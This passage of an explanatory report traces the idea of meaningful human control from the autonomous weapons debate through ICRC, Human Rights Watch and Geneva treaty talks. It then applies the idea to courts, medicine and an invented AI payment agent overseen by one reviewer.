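# Meaningful human control over AI systems: what it requires and how much is enough

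## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have real, not just nominal, control over an automated system. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after launch with no further human decision. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, introduced the phrase to that debate. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, public administration and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out multi-step tasks.

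Hardly anyone in these debates argues for machines free of all human control, but people disagree about what humans must be able to do for their control to count as real. On one view, they need only be able to limit the system, stop it and answer for what it does. A more demanding view also requires them to understand the system's decisions, judge those decisions by their own values and be able to redirect the system.

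### Why "human control" needed an adjective

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise, then compared it with a doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011. The note describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. The ministry expected testing to be slow and very expensive, but thought such an attack would be legal if the controlling system could be shown to have properly assessed the rules of war.

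The promise and the note are compatible if read loosely enough. As Article 36 pointed out, somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous, so a government could launch the aircraft in the note and still claim that a human controlled it. Article 36 held that setting parameters is plainly not enough and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

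Article 36 named three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that area. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The words "individual attacks" also mattered. One attack may include several objects, but in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each require a fresh look at the target and its surroundings.

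The two cases that people now associate with the phrase came seven months later, in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss such weapons. One is a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to anybody. According to the memo, no state was likely to defend that. In the other case, a person sits at the controls and presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. The weapon cannot fire unless the person acts, but a wire connecting the light to the trigger could do the same job. Article 36 (2015) later told British members of parliament that the word "meaningful" was there because control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer instructs. Article 36 (2016) used the two cases as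 premises and said that the person at the button lacks "cognitive clarity or awareness".

The memo placed a weapon that armies already had, the sensor-fused munition, between these extremes. A commander fires it over a chosen area, where it strikes the first object that its sensors match to a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. That object might be a tractor or a school bus, and the commander has no say in the choice after launch. Even so, Article 36 did not treat the weapon as simply out of control. It judged control by how much the commander knew and how tightly she had limited the weapon. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, she can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and call the attack off if necessary.

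The proposal left much open, perhaps on purpose. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase, according to Heather Roff, a researcher who began working with him on it in 2014. Roff recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. A phrase chosen for that purpose has to be acceptable to parties who disagree, which helps explain why they were still arguing about its content a decade later.

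### In, on and out of the loop

An older set of terms was already in use, and many people still think it settles the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets but fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With humans *out of the loop*, it does so without any human input. The terms apply easily outside warfare, where a person may have to approve each action, be able to watch and intervene, or have no part once the system is running.

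The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises a system while it runs, as distinct from the people who design, own or regulate it. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines the term more narrowly, and rather circularly, as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this definition when comparing the directive with its 2012 version.

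Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a sharper account of the loop by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could be made, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision would be made anyway but the person could block or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. A person's role can differ between functions of the same machine. A driver may have to confirm every lane change (a gate) and be free to override the route (a switch), while emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in. But Baum and Laux also count it as a form of on-the-loop involvement if the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand and readjust it after seeing how they behave.

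All of this describes a person's position. By the gate test, the person at Article 36's fire button is fully in the loop. Baum and Laux say explicitly that the right position is usually necessary but never sufficient, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. Human Rights Watch had already classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so slight. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but granted that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

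Roff goes further and calls the loop an unhelpful construct. She argues that meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force, not about having a person fire every shot. The 2013 paper only partly supports her. Article 36 wanted a human operator to start each attack by a positive action, but one attack could cover several targets, so the operator did not have to act separately for each one.

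### Who answers for the harm

Even if a weapon hits the right targets, it matters whether the person operating it understood what they were doing, partly because of blame. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The worry is that the machine cannot bear responsibility, while the people around it did not choose the harmful act and perhaps could not have foreseen it.

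*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines how such gaps in responsibility relate to control. It notes that some kinds of legal liability require only a simple causal connection between a person and an event, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that wants somebody to answer for an autonomous weapon can always name the person who pressed the button. But that person had no knowledge of the target, so a conviction would be unfair and a court might well refuse one. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the system should respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands it (tracing).

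The same problem arises in office work. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that simply adding a human to an automated decision process does not ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability from the system. In the worst case, the accountability gap remains but is hidden because a person's name is on the form.

Philosophers define the responsibility gap in more than one way. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines it as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign to people and the amount that somebody should bear according to strong intuitions. On this definition, a gap can be partial. An operator may deserve some blame, but far less than the harm seems to warrant. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes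 two narrower ones to replace it.

### From weapons to cars, clinics and agents

Concern about responsibility also carried the phrase beyond the military debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discussed armed drones alongside a fatal 2016 crash, in which a car driving itself mistook a large white truck for part of the sky, and they meant their account to cover both. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cover driving, medical diagnosis and the courts. They argue that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect.

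UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to shorten "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Civilian uses of AI raise the same problem. In a hospital, the counterpart of an individual attack might be each diagnosis or the decision to adopt the tool at all, and these call for different people with different skills. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* follows the phrase from weapons to cars to AI in general, and finds that most people who use it act as if its meaning were clear.

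AI agents make meaningful human control harder because they act quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it. The research institute Data & Society studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory. Its paper *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: steering an agent beforehand by setting its task and permissions, monitoring it while it works, and auditing its actions afterwards. According to the paper, all three are necessary and each has limits.

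### How often people act, and how much they grasp

These disputes involve two scales that people often confuse. The first is the *extent of involvement*, meaning how often a person acts and at what point. Terms like "human in the loop" describe positions on this scale. The second runs from thin to thick control. Control is *thin* when people can limit the system, stop it and answer for it, without understanding or judging its individual decisions. It is *thick* when they can also understand those decisions, judge them by their own values and redirect the system.

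Suppose a benefits office decides claims by computer, and a clerk approves every decision without reading it. He is involved in every claim and could refuse a decision or halt the process, but his control is thin. A senior official acts only once a year, when she studies the system's mistakes and whom they hurt, settles which claims it may decide alone, and changes those limits if she dislikes the results. She is less involved than the clerk, but her control may well be thicker. Involvement and control can also go together, as they do for a radiologist who examines every scan herself before looking at what the software flagged. The official's case is contentious because she understands how the system treats kinds of claim but has never seen the particular claim it wrongly refused this morning. Some would say that nobody had thick control over that claim.

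Article 36's fire button example rules out empty control but leaves open how much control is needed. Those who want thick control condemn it because the person pressing the button understands nothing, but those who accept thin control can also condemn it, since the person has set no limits on the weapon and could not fairly be held responsible for a strike they knew nothing about.

"Thin" and "thick" are convenient labels here, not established terms for human control. The nearest use is in Robbins (2020), *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, which applies them to the judgements that people delegate to machines. "Bad" is a thin evaluation, while "suspicious" is thick because it also describes, and Robbins would leave both to humans. That usage goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who seems to have taken the word "thick" from Gilbert Ryle's "thick description", according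 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Thick control also differs from the "thick alignment" of Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Her lecture, as summarised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, called for close study of the social setting in which people use AI, not for a particular kind of control over it.

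### Two thousand payments a day

This report uses an invented but ordinary case to compare the rival views. A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads the invoices, checks them against orders, decides what to pay and when, and makes about 2,000 payments a day. One human reviewer supervises the agent and can hold any payment or stop the agent altogether.

Suppose the company puts her in the loop, so that no payment goes out until she approves it. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, which gives her 14.4 seconds per payment if she never pauses. That is enough time to read a name and an amount, but hardly enough to check whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. The company could instead put her on the loop, where she watches payments on a screen as they go out. Or she could spend her mornings setting limits (a ceiling for each payment, a list of approved accounts,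 a rule that changed bank details must be confirmed by phone) and her afternoons reviewing a sample of what the agent did the day before.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses much larger dangers, but its argument about control also applies to this small one. Effective control need not mean manual approval of every action, since people may approve actions they cannot adequately evaluate. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide some of the control, provided that people can still restrain the system when conditions change. The paper also notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. If the reviewer stops the agent at noon, somebody at the company has to know how to make the thousand or so payments still waiting.

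## The view that a person must judge each grave decision

The most demanding account of meaningful human control holds that when life, liberty or serious harm is at stake, a person must weigh the particular case before the system acts. On this view, limits, a stop switch or a signature cannot replace that judgment. Human Rights Watch took roughly this position in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June 2026. The briefing calls for "deliberative and informed decision-making" whenever armies use force, at a speed and scale that the people involved can mentally handle. It also asks states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have such guarantees.

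The briefing deals with software that recommends targets, not with weapons that fire by themselves, so a person formally makes every decision. Human Rights Watch doubts that this means much. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to name tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male, though they knew the system made mistakes. One officer reportedly said he added only a rubber stamp. On this view, the officers had no meaningful control even though they were fully in the loop.

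### Sharkey's five levels

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Noel Sharkey, 2018) distinguishes real judgement from rubber-stamping with a scale adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote the paper for diplomats.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
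| 2 | Chooses targets from a list that a program supplies | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Has no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

His reasons come from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think fast, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. For example, they might take a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't noticed the wolf hunting his goats. Slow thinking can catch such errors, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

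At level 1 the commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, can notice what has changed since the attack was planned, and has time to consider whether it is necessary and whom it may harm. Level 2 can meet the same standard, although people are tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency of people who see a single recommendation to stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which in his view undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He blames the need for a fast veto for the deaths of three airmen during the Iraq war, when the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

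The distinction between levels 2 and 3 is the weakest part of the scale. A level 2 list with only one target on it becomes level 3. Yet an officer who receives a single proposed target and studies the footage for an hour deliberates more than one who picks from ten targets in a minute. Sharkey could answer that people who see a single recommendation seldom spend an hour on it, but that depends on the operators and their screens, and better design might change it. The five conditions at the end of his paper express the view better than the levels do. They require full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. The first is so strict that much ordinary long-range fire would fail it.

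### Why the law seems to need a person

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes the legal argument most fully. Its argument begins with three duties. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

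The answers depend on context. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law protects him from attack if he does it for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses that protection for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle may look, to a sensor, much like a soldier about to raise one to fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a wish to negotiate. Proportionality is harder still to judge, since it compares civilian deaths with a military gain that changes during the battle. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its *target profile*, a general pattern such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, and the ICRC argues that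 no such pattern can account for all these considerations.

Finally, the law places its duties on human beings, in some places explicitly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

The second step may not stay true. As The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) pointed out, the ICRC conceded that objections based on the limits of technology hold only as long as those limits do. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, considers it unlikely that a weapon could ever read people as well as a person can. That is a forecast, and AI is improving too quickly to base a permanent rule on it. The last step does not depend on what machines can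 do, but it shows only that a commander must answer for the judgement. She already relies on scouts and radar that she has good reason to trust, and she might one day have equally good reason to trust a machine's reading of a scene.

Critics also doubt that human judgement is worth protecting. Soldiers are often exhausted, frightened or angry, and officers approve strikes from far away on other people's word. Human Rights Watch admits that people violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can also respect the rights of others and can understand and face the consequences when they do not. This is true, but it also matters to civilians whether a person or a machine is more likely to kill them. Article 36's *Ban autonomous armed robots* accepted that people sometimes tell military from civilian imperfectly, but held that the task is still one for human beings.

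ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) disputes the promise of better machines. It observes that promoters often call new weapons more humane and precise, while today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair warning about promoters' claims, but it doesn't show how much of the devastation was due to the technology and how much to the choices of the commanders who used it. If good trials found that a machine made half as many unlawful strikes as trained soldiers in the same conditions, the legal argument would give little reason to prefer the soldiers.

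### Killing that nobody considered

The argument from dignity is meant to show that killing by a machine is wrong even if the machine never makes an error. In Human Rights Watch's version, every person has inherent worth, and whether a killing respects that worth depends on the process behind it as well as the result. Somebody must therefore understand the value of the person's life and what its loss means. A machine cannot understand this, and the developers who wrote its target profile did so long before the attack, with only a type of person in mind.

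Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that when machines decide whether to use force against people, those people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2024). He also wanted a human being to bear the moral burden of each death. Human Rights Watch adds that a soldier who pities an enemy may hold fire even when the law would let him shoot, while a machine, which lacks compassion, would not hold back for that reason.

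Some opponents of autonomous weapons would rather rely on dignity than on law. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* gives two reasons. Engineers might one day fix a machine's mistakes about civilians, and an argument about civilians alone suggests that machines may kill any number of combatants.

The usual reply is that the same objection applies to artillery. A gun crew shelling a wood where an enemy company has dug in knows nothing about the individuals it will kill. If dignity requires somebody to consider each of them, the crew violates it as much as an autonomous weapon does. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes this reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. The paper calls the distinction between these weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

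Defenders of the argument can accept the consequence and condemn much of conventional warfare too, but few armies would follow them. Or they can require only that someone decide, close to the time, that the people in this particular place may be killed. The officer commanding the guns does decide that, and so does an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into the same wood for ten minutes. An officer who releases one over a whole province for a week does not, because she has no idea who will be there. This weaker argument still condemns some weapons, but it demands tight limits and no longer requires a person to judge each case.

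Dignity seems to matter more where a weapon replaces a person who would have met the victim face to face, such as a police officer at a checkpoint who could listen to an explanation, than where it replaces an artillery shell. In one of his strongest statements, reported in ICRC (2018), Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

### Judgement that goes out of date

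Another argument for judging at the last moment is that a sound assessment can become outdated before the strike. A strike has to be lawful when it lands, but the user of an autonomous weapon assesses the situation when she switches it on. In between, a soldier may be wounded and within seconds become protected from attack, or a bus that carried troops in the morning may be taking civilians home.

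Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares such weapons to a chess program, whose programmer presses "start" but does not choose the moves. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch. Both are right, since the launch is a human decision but does not settle whom the weapon will strike. In its legal reading, the ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, the last moment at which a person can assess it. The commander must therefore be satisfied before activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Attackers also have a continuing duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own.

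A human decision can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. An officer may approve a list of targets the evening before, and a long-range missile may be in the air for an hour. The difference is one of degree, and the ICRC more or less treats it that way, since it says the risk grows with the area, the duration and the pace of change, so ten minutes over empty sea may matter less than ten seconds in a crowded street.

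A harder objection is that there may be no time for a last-minute judgement. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) noted that people cannot react fast enough to stop an anti-tank rocket, so armies fit vehicles with systems that shoot rockets down automatically. Requiring a person to approve each interception would leave the crew unprotected. But there is also little to judge, because the target is an incoming rocket and that will not change before it is intercepted. Supervisors can still switch the system off if civilians come close.

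In other cases, armies create the time pressure themselves. British forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as a way to cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that shortens its own time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. The ICRC reasons similarly that if another available weapon would have left time for a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. These arguments work well when an army chooses to hurry, but less well when the enemy is already fast, because the side that stops to deliberate may lose people. Supporters of the view must accept that loss or make an exception, and an exception for any fast enemy could become very wide.

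### The ICRC's case against weapons that target people

The ICRC combines these arguments in its proposal for a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons only if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, or if the weapons target people directly. The rest could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships, in places without civilians. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use and require effective human supervision.

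The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defines the proposed ban on targeting people as covering any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, and it worries about wounded and surrendering soldiers as much as about civilians. Swarms of these weapons might leave no survivors, which could breach the prohibition on denying quarter. The weapons could also spread to criminals and terrorists, and to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

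There are precedents for protecting people more than objects. The 1997 treaty on landmines bans mines set off by people but not those made for vehicles, and states banned blinding laser weapons before they were in wide use. The ICRC also points out that armies now use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, so banning their use against people would mostly preserve current practice. But the experts' draft contained no such ban, and the treaty's review conference in November failed to agree a clear mandate for negotiations, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from 3 December, renewed the call for a ban.

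The proposal makes good legal sense, but it does not fit the dignity argument very well, because tanks and warships have crews. Under the ICRC's rules, a machine could select a tank and kill the four soldiers inside, whom nobody has considered, but it could not select a soldier standing next to the tank. The ICRC can explain this difference by pointing out that a tank stays a military objective while a soldier may surrender or collapse at any moment, but that does not answer someone who objects to unconsidered death as such. The ICRC's position paper leaves ethical concerns outside its scope. The ICRC comes close to demanding a human judgement in every case for weapons aimed at people, but for weapons aimed at objects it accepts judgement in advance within strict limits, which is less than Sharkey asks for.

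### Courts, welfare and medicine

Human Rights Watch applies the view to policing. Protesters may wear helmets or gas masks, carry mock weapons or push and shove without being violent, and an officer can talk to them before deciding whether force is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly.

The view extends naturally to criminal courts. A fair sentence depends on circumstances that no form can cover in advance, and a risk score based on old records may be outdated because the defendant has changed. A defendant can reasonably insist that a person hear him before the state takes away his liberty. The objection about speed hardly applies, since a court can usually wait.

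Welfare software that wrongly grants a claim loses the office some money, but the harm may be grave if it wrongly stops a family's only income. An office could therefore let the software approve claims by itself but require an official to read the whole file before refusing or ending one.

The view fits medicine worst. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without waiting for a person to decide. The stakes are as high as on a battlefield, yet hardly anyone thinks this insults the patient, who agreed to it and wants it to be quick. This suggests that the dignity argument applies to harm, punishment or refusal that others impose on a person, rather than to every high-stakes decision. Denying somebody a transplant is closer to a court's decision, and the demand for human judgement is much stronger there. For a diagnosis, the main question is whether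 the doctor or the machine is right more often, and researchers can find that out through trials.

On this view, the reviewer at the company that pays its suppliers through an AI agent need not judge each of the 2,000 daily payments, because most are not grave decisions. Refusing to pay a small firm that needs the money for wages might be grave, and so might reporting a supplier for fraud. If there are 20 such cases a day, she has 24 minutes for each, compared with 14.4 seconds if she reviewed every payment. But somebody has to pick out those cases, and if the agent does it, she will not see any grave case that it misclassifies as routine.

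## The view that control can be exercised in advance by setting limits

People who cannot judge each of a system's decisions may still be able to set in advance which decisions it can make. On this view, a commander controls an autonomous weapon if, before launching it, she limits what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and has good reason to think that anything it does within those limits will be acceptable. She need not see the target at the moment of the strike. The reviewer who supervises the payment agent could likewise set its limits in the morning and then let the payments go out.

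Several military powers hold some version of this view. It also shaped the text on autonomous weapons that states negotiated in Geneva from 2024 to 2026, which is probably the closest governments have come to agreeing on what human control means.

### Weapons that nobody steered after launch

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that a definition of meaningful human control is not much use if most weapons in history would fail it. People have always used weapons that they could not steer or call back. An archer cannot influence an arrow after releasing it, but is still considered to have control over the bow.

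Their own standard has three parts, none of which requires the person using the weapon to watch it after launch. She must make an informed and conscious decision to use it. She must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained her, well enough for her to control its use.

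Horowitz and Scharre also noticed that some supporters of the phrase saw human control as a means of obeying the existing laws of war, while others wanted it to be a separate principle. Under that principle, a weapon could be unacceptable for lack of control even if it only ever hit lawful targets. States were still divided on this question in September 2026.

The comparison with arrows leaves out the main difference, which is that an autonomous weapon selects its target. An archer may be unsure where an arrow will land, but the user of an autonomous weapon may also be unsure what it will select. Homing weapons are a closer comparison. In 1943 the German navy began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, and submarine crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing one, in case it homed in on their own boat. The captain could not choose which ship the torpedo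 hit after firing it. To the extent that he controlled it, he did so by knowing which ships were within its range and keeping his own boat quiet. This history therefore supports control by advance limits, but only for people who know a good deal about what else is within the weapon's range.

### Many people, at different times

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes spread control over a longer period in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Before a war, people design, test and buy weapons, write the rules for them and train the users. During it, commanders plan and carry out attacks. Afterwards, somebody investigates what happened and holds people to account. A failure in one period can undo good work in another. For example, a careful commander can do little with a poorly tested weapon.

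In the same year, Article 36, Moyes's organisation, proposed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. The third element includes a chance to intervene, so Article 36 does not rely only on limits set in advance.

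Merel Ekelhof argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control lies in the whole military targeting process, rather than with one operator using one weapon. Before a pilot takes off, a commander sets the aims, analysts study possible targets, lawyers advise, and planners pick a weapon and estimate the damage. On a planned mission, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud relies on coordinates he cannot check. People who look for meaningful control only in the cockpit will therefore find very little of it, even though the bomb is not autonomous.

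That is a fair description of how armies work, and it explains why limits set by planners can be a serious form of control. It can also make control look better than it is. An analyst may identify a building as a headquarters in March, a lawyer may approve the strike on her evidence, and a pilot may bomb it in April. All three may be competent, and still nobody may have asked whether a family has moved in since March. When control is spread over many people, somebody has to be responsible for combining what they know.

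### The American standard

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 instead requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive relies heavily on limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must also review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive them.

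The word "judgment" matters because a person can exercise it without controlling the machine from moment to moment. A commander may think hard about whether to use force in a certain place and then release a weapon that she cannot recall. "Appropriate" lets the level vary. A ship's defence against incoming missiles may need less human judgement at the time of firing than a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town. But the directive does not specify the level each weapon needs, and nobody outside the American government can enforce it. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, treated "appropriate levels of human judgement" as one of several possible levels of control, alongside "significant" and "effective" control.

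At the Geneva talks in 2025, the United States objected to making human control a standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats said that states understood the various phrases differently, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave still more room for interpretation. They wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures, and warned against a "subjective approach" that would vary from state to state. This is a good argument for listing concrete limits and against using the word "appropriate".

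### The limits in the Geneva draft

The talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts, a body under the CCW. From 2024, its task was to draw up elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It worked by consensus, which in practice gave every state a veto. The idea of basing rules on human control was already familiar. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had worked with the ICRC on what type and degree of human control weapons need in practice, as a possible basis for international limits (SIPRI 2020).

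Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures by which states should ensure it:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular for the way it identifies, selects and attacks targets.
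- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
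- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects, to reduce the danger to civilians.

A separate provision prohibited any use of these weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Together these rules state nearly the whole view. They require people to foresee what the weapon will do, confine it, keep it from rewriting its own limits and make sure that it stops. A weapon that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could recall it before then.

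The draft did not settle whether control could be *indirect*. Control is direct when a person steers the weapon or approves each attack, and indirect when it works through limits, tests and technical safeguards people have put in place. In den Bosch submitted a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations were still debating the term's meaning that September.

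A year later, in the group's debate of 1 September 2026, hardly anyone demanded constant direct control (United Nations, 2026, machine-made transcript). Czechia gave perhaps the fullest defence of indirect control. Czech diplomats said that people exercise judgement during legal review, testing and preparation, when they define the weapon's purpose, its permissible targets, its limits in space and time and the conditions for starting and stopping it, and that they need not exercise that judgement again immediately before each attack. The diplomats added that a machine may recognise or classify objects but may not make the legal assessment, and that a human must decide to use the weapon in the particular operation.

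France took a similar position, saying that control could range from direct to indirect depending on the weapon, the mission and the place. Even Austria and Ireland, which wanted a stronger text, agreed that people did not have to exercise direct control all the time. But they refused to accept that a single judgement before launch could cover everything the weapon did afterwards.

### Does setting limits count as choosing the target?

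The group had to decide whether a commander who tells a weapon to attack tanks has chosen its targets, because the answer affected which weapons its text covered. The draft excluded weapons whose users had determined the specific target or group of targets, since a missile that flies to one ship picked by an officer is hardly autonomous in the sense that worries people.

Norway explained the distinction with examples. An officer has chosen a specific target by naming an enemy vehicle with a certain number plate or pointing to a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, but not by sending a weapon against enemy combatants in general. Israel thought it mattered who determined the target, not precisely when the attack took place, because a human who had picked the target had already made the critical judgement. Brazil feared that this would exclude too much from the rules, such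 as a weapon sent after a named target in circumstances that its operators knew nothing about. Singapore replied that people can determine only the expected circumstances of an attack, because the weather changes and enemies move.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch put on record the understanding that a "specific group" includes a particular formation the attackers have identified, but not a category of targets within which the weapon determines which objects to attack, according to another United Nations transcript. The final text covers systems that can find, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

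States therefore agreed that a person who sets a target category limits which targets the weapon can select but does not select them, a distinction that supporters of advance limits sometimes blur. The limits may be enough to count as control, but the weapon is still autonomous.

### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

The sharpest dispute of the final week was over word order. Under the June 2026 draft, using these weapons lawfully required "human judgement and control". In August the chair suggested "control and human judgement" instead. "Human" clearly applies to both nouns in the June wording, but in the chair's version it may apply only to "judgement", so the control could come from a machine.

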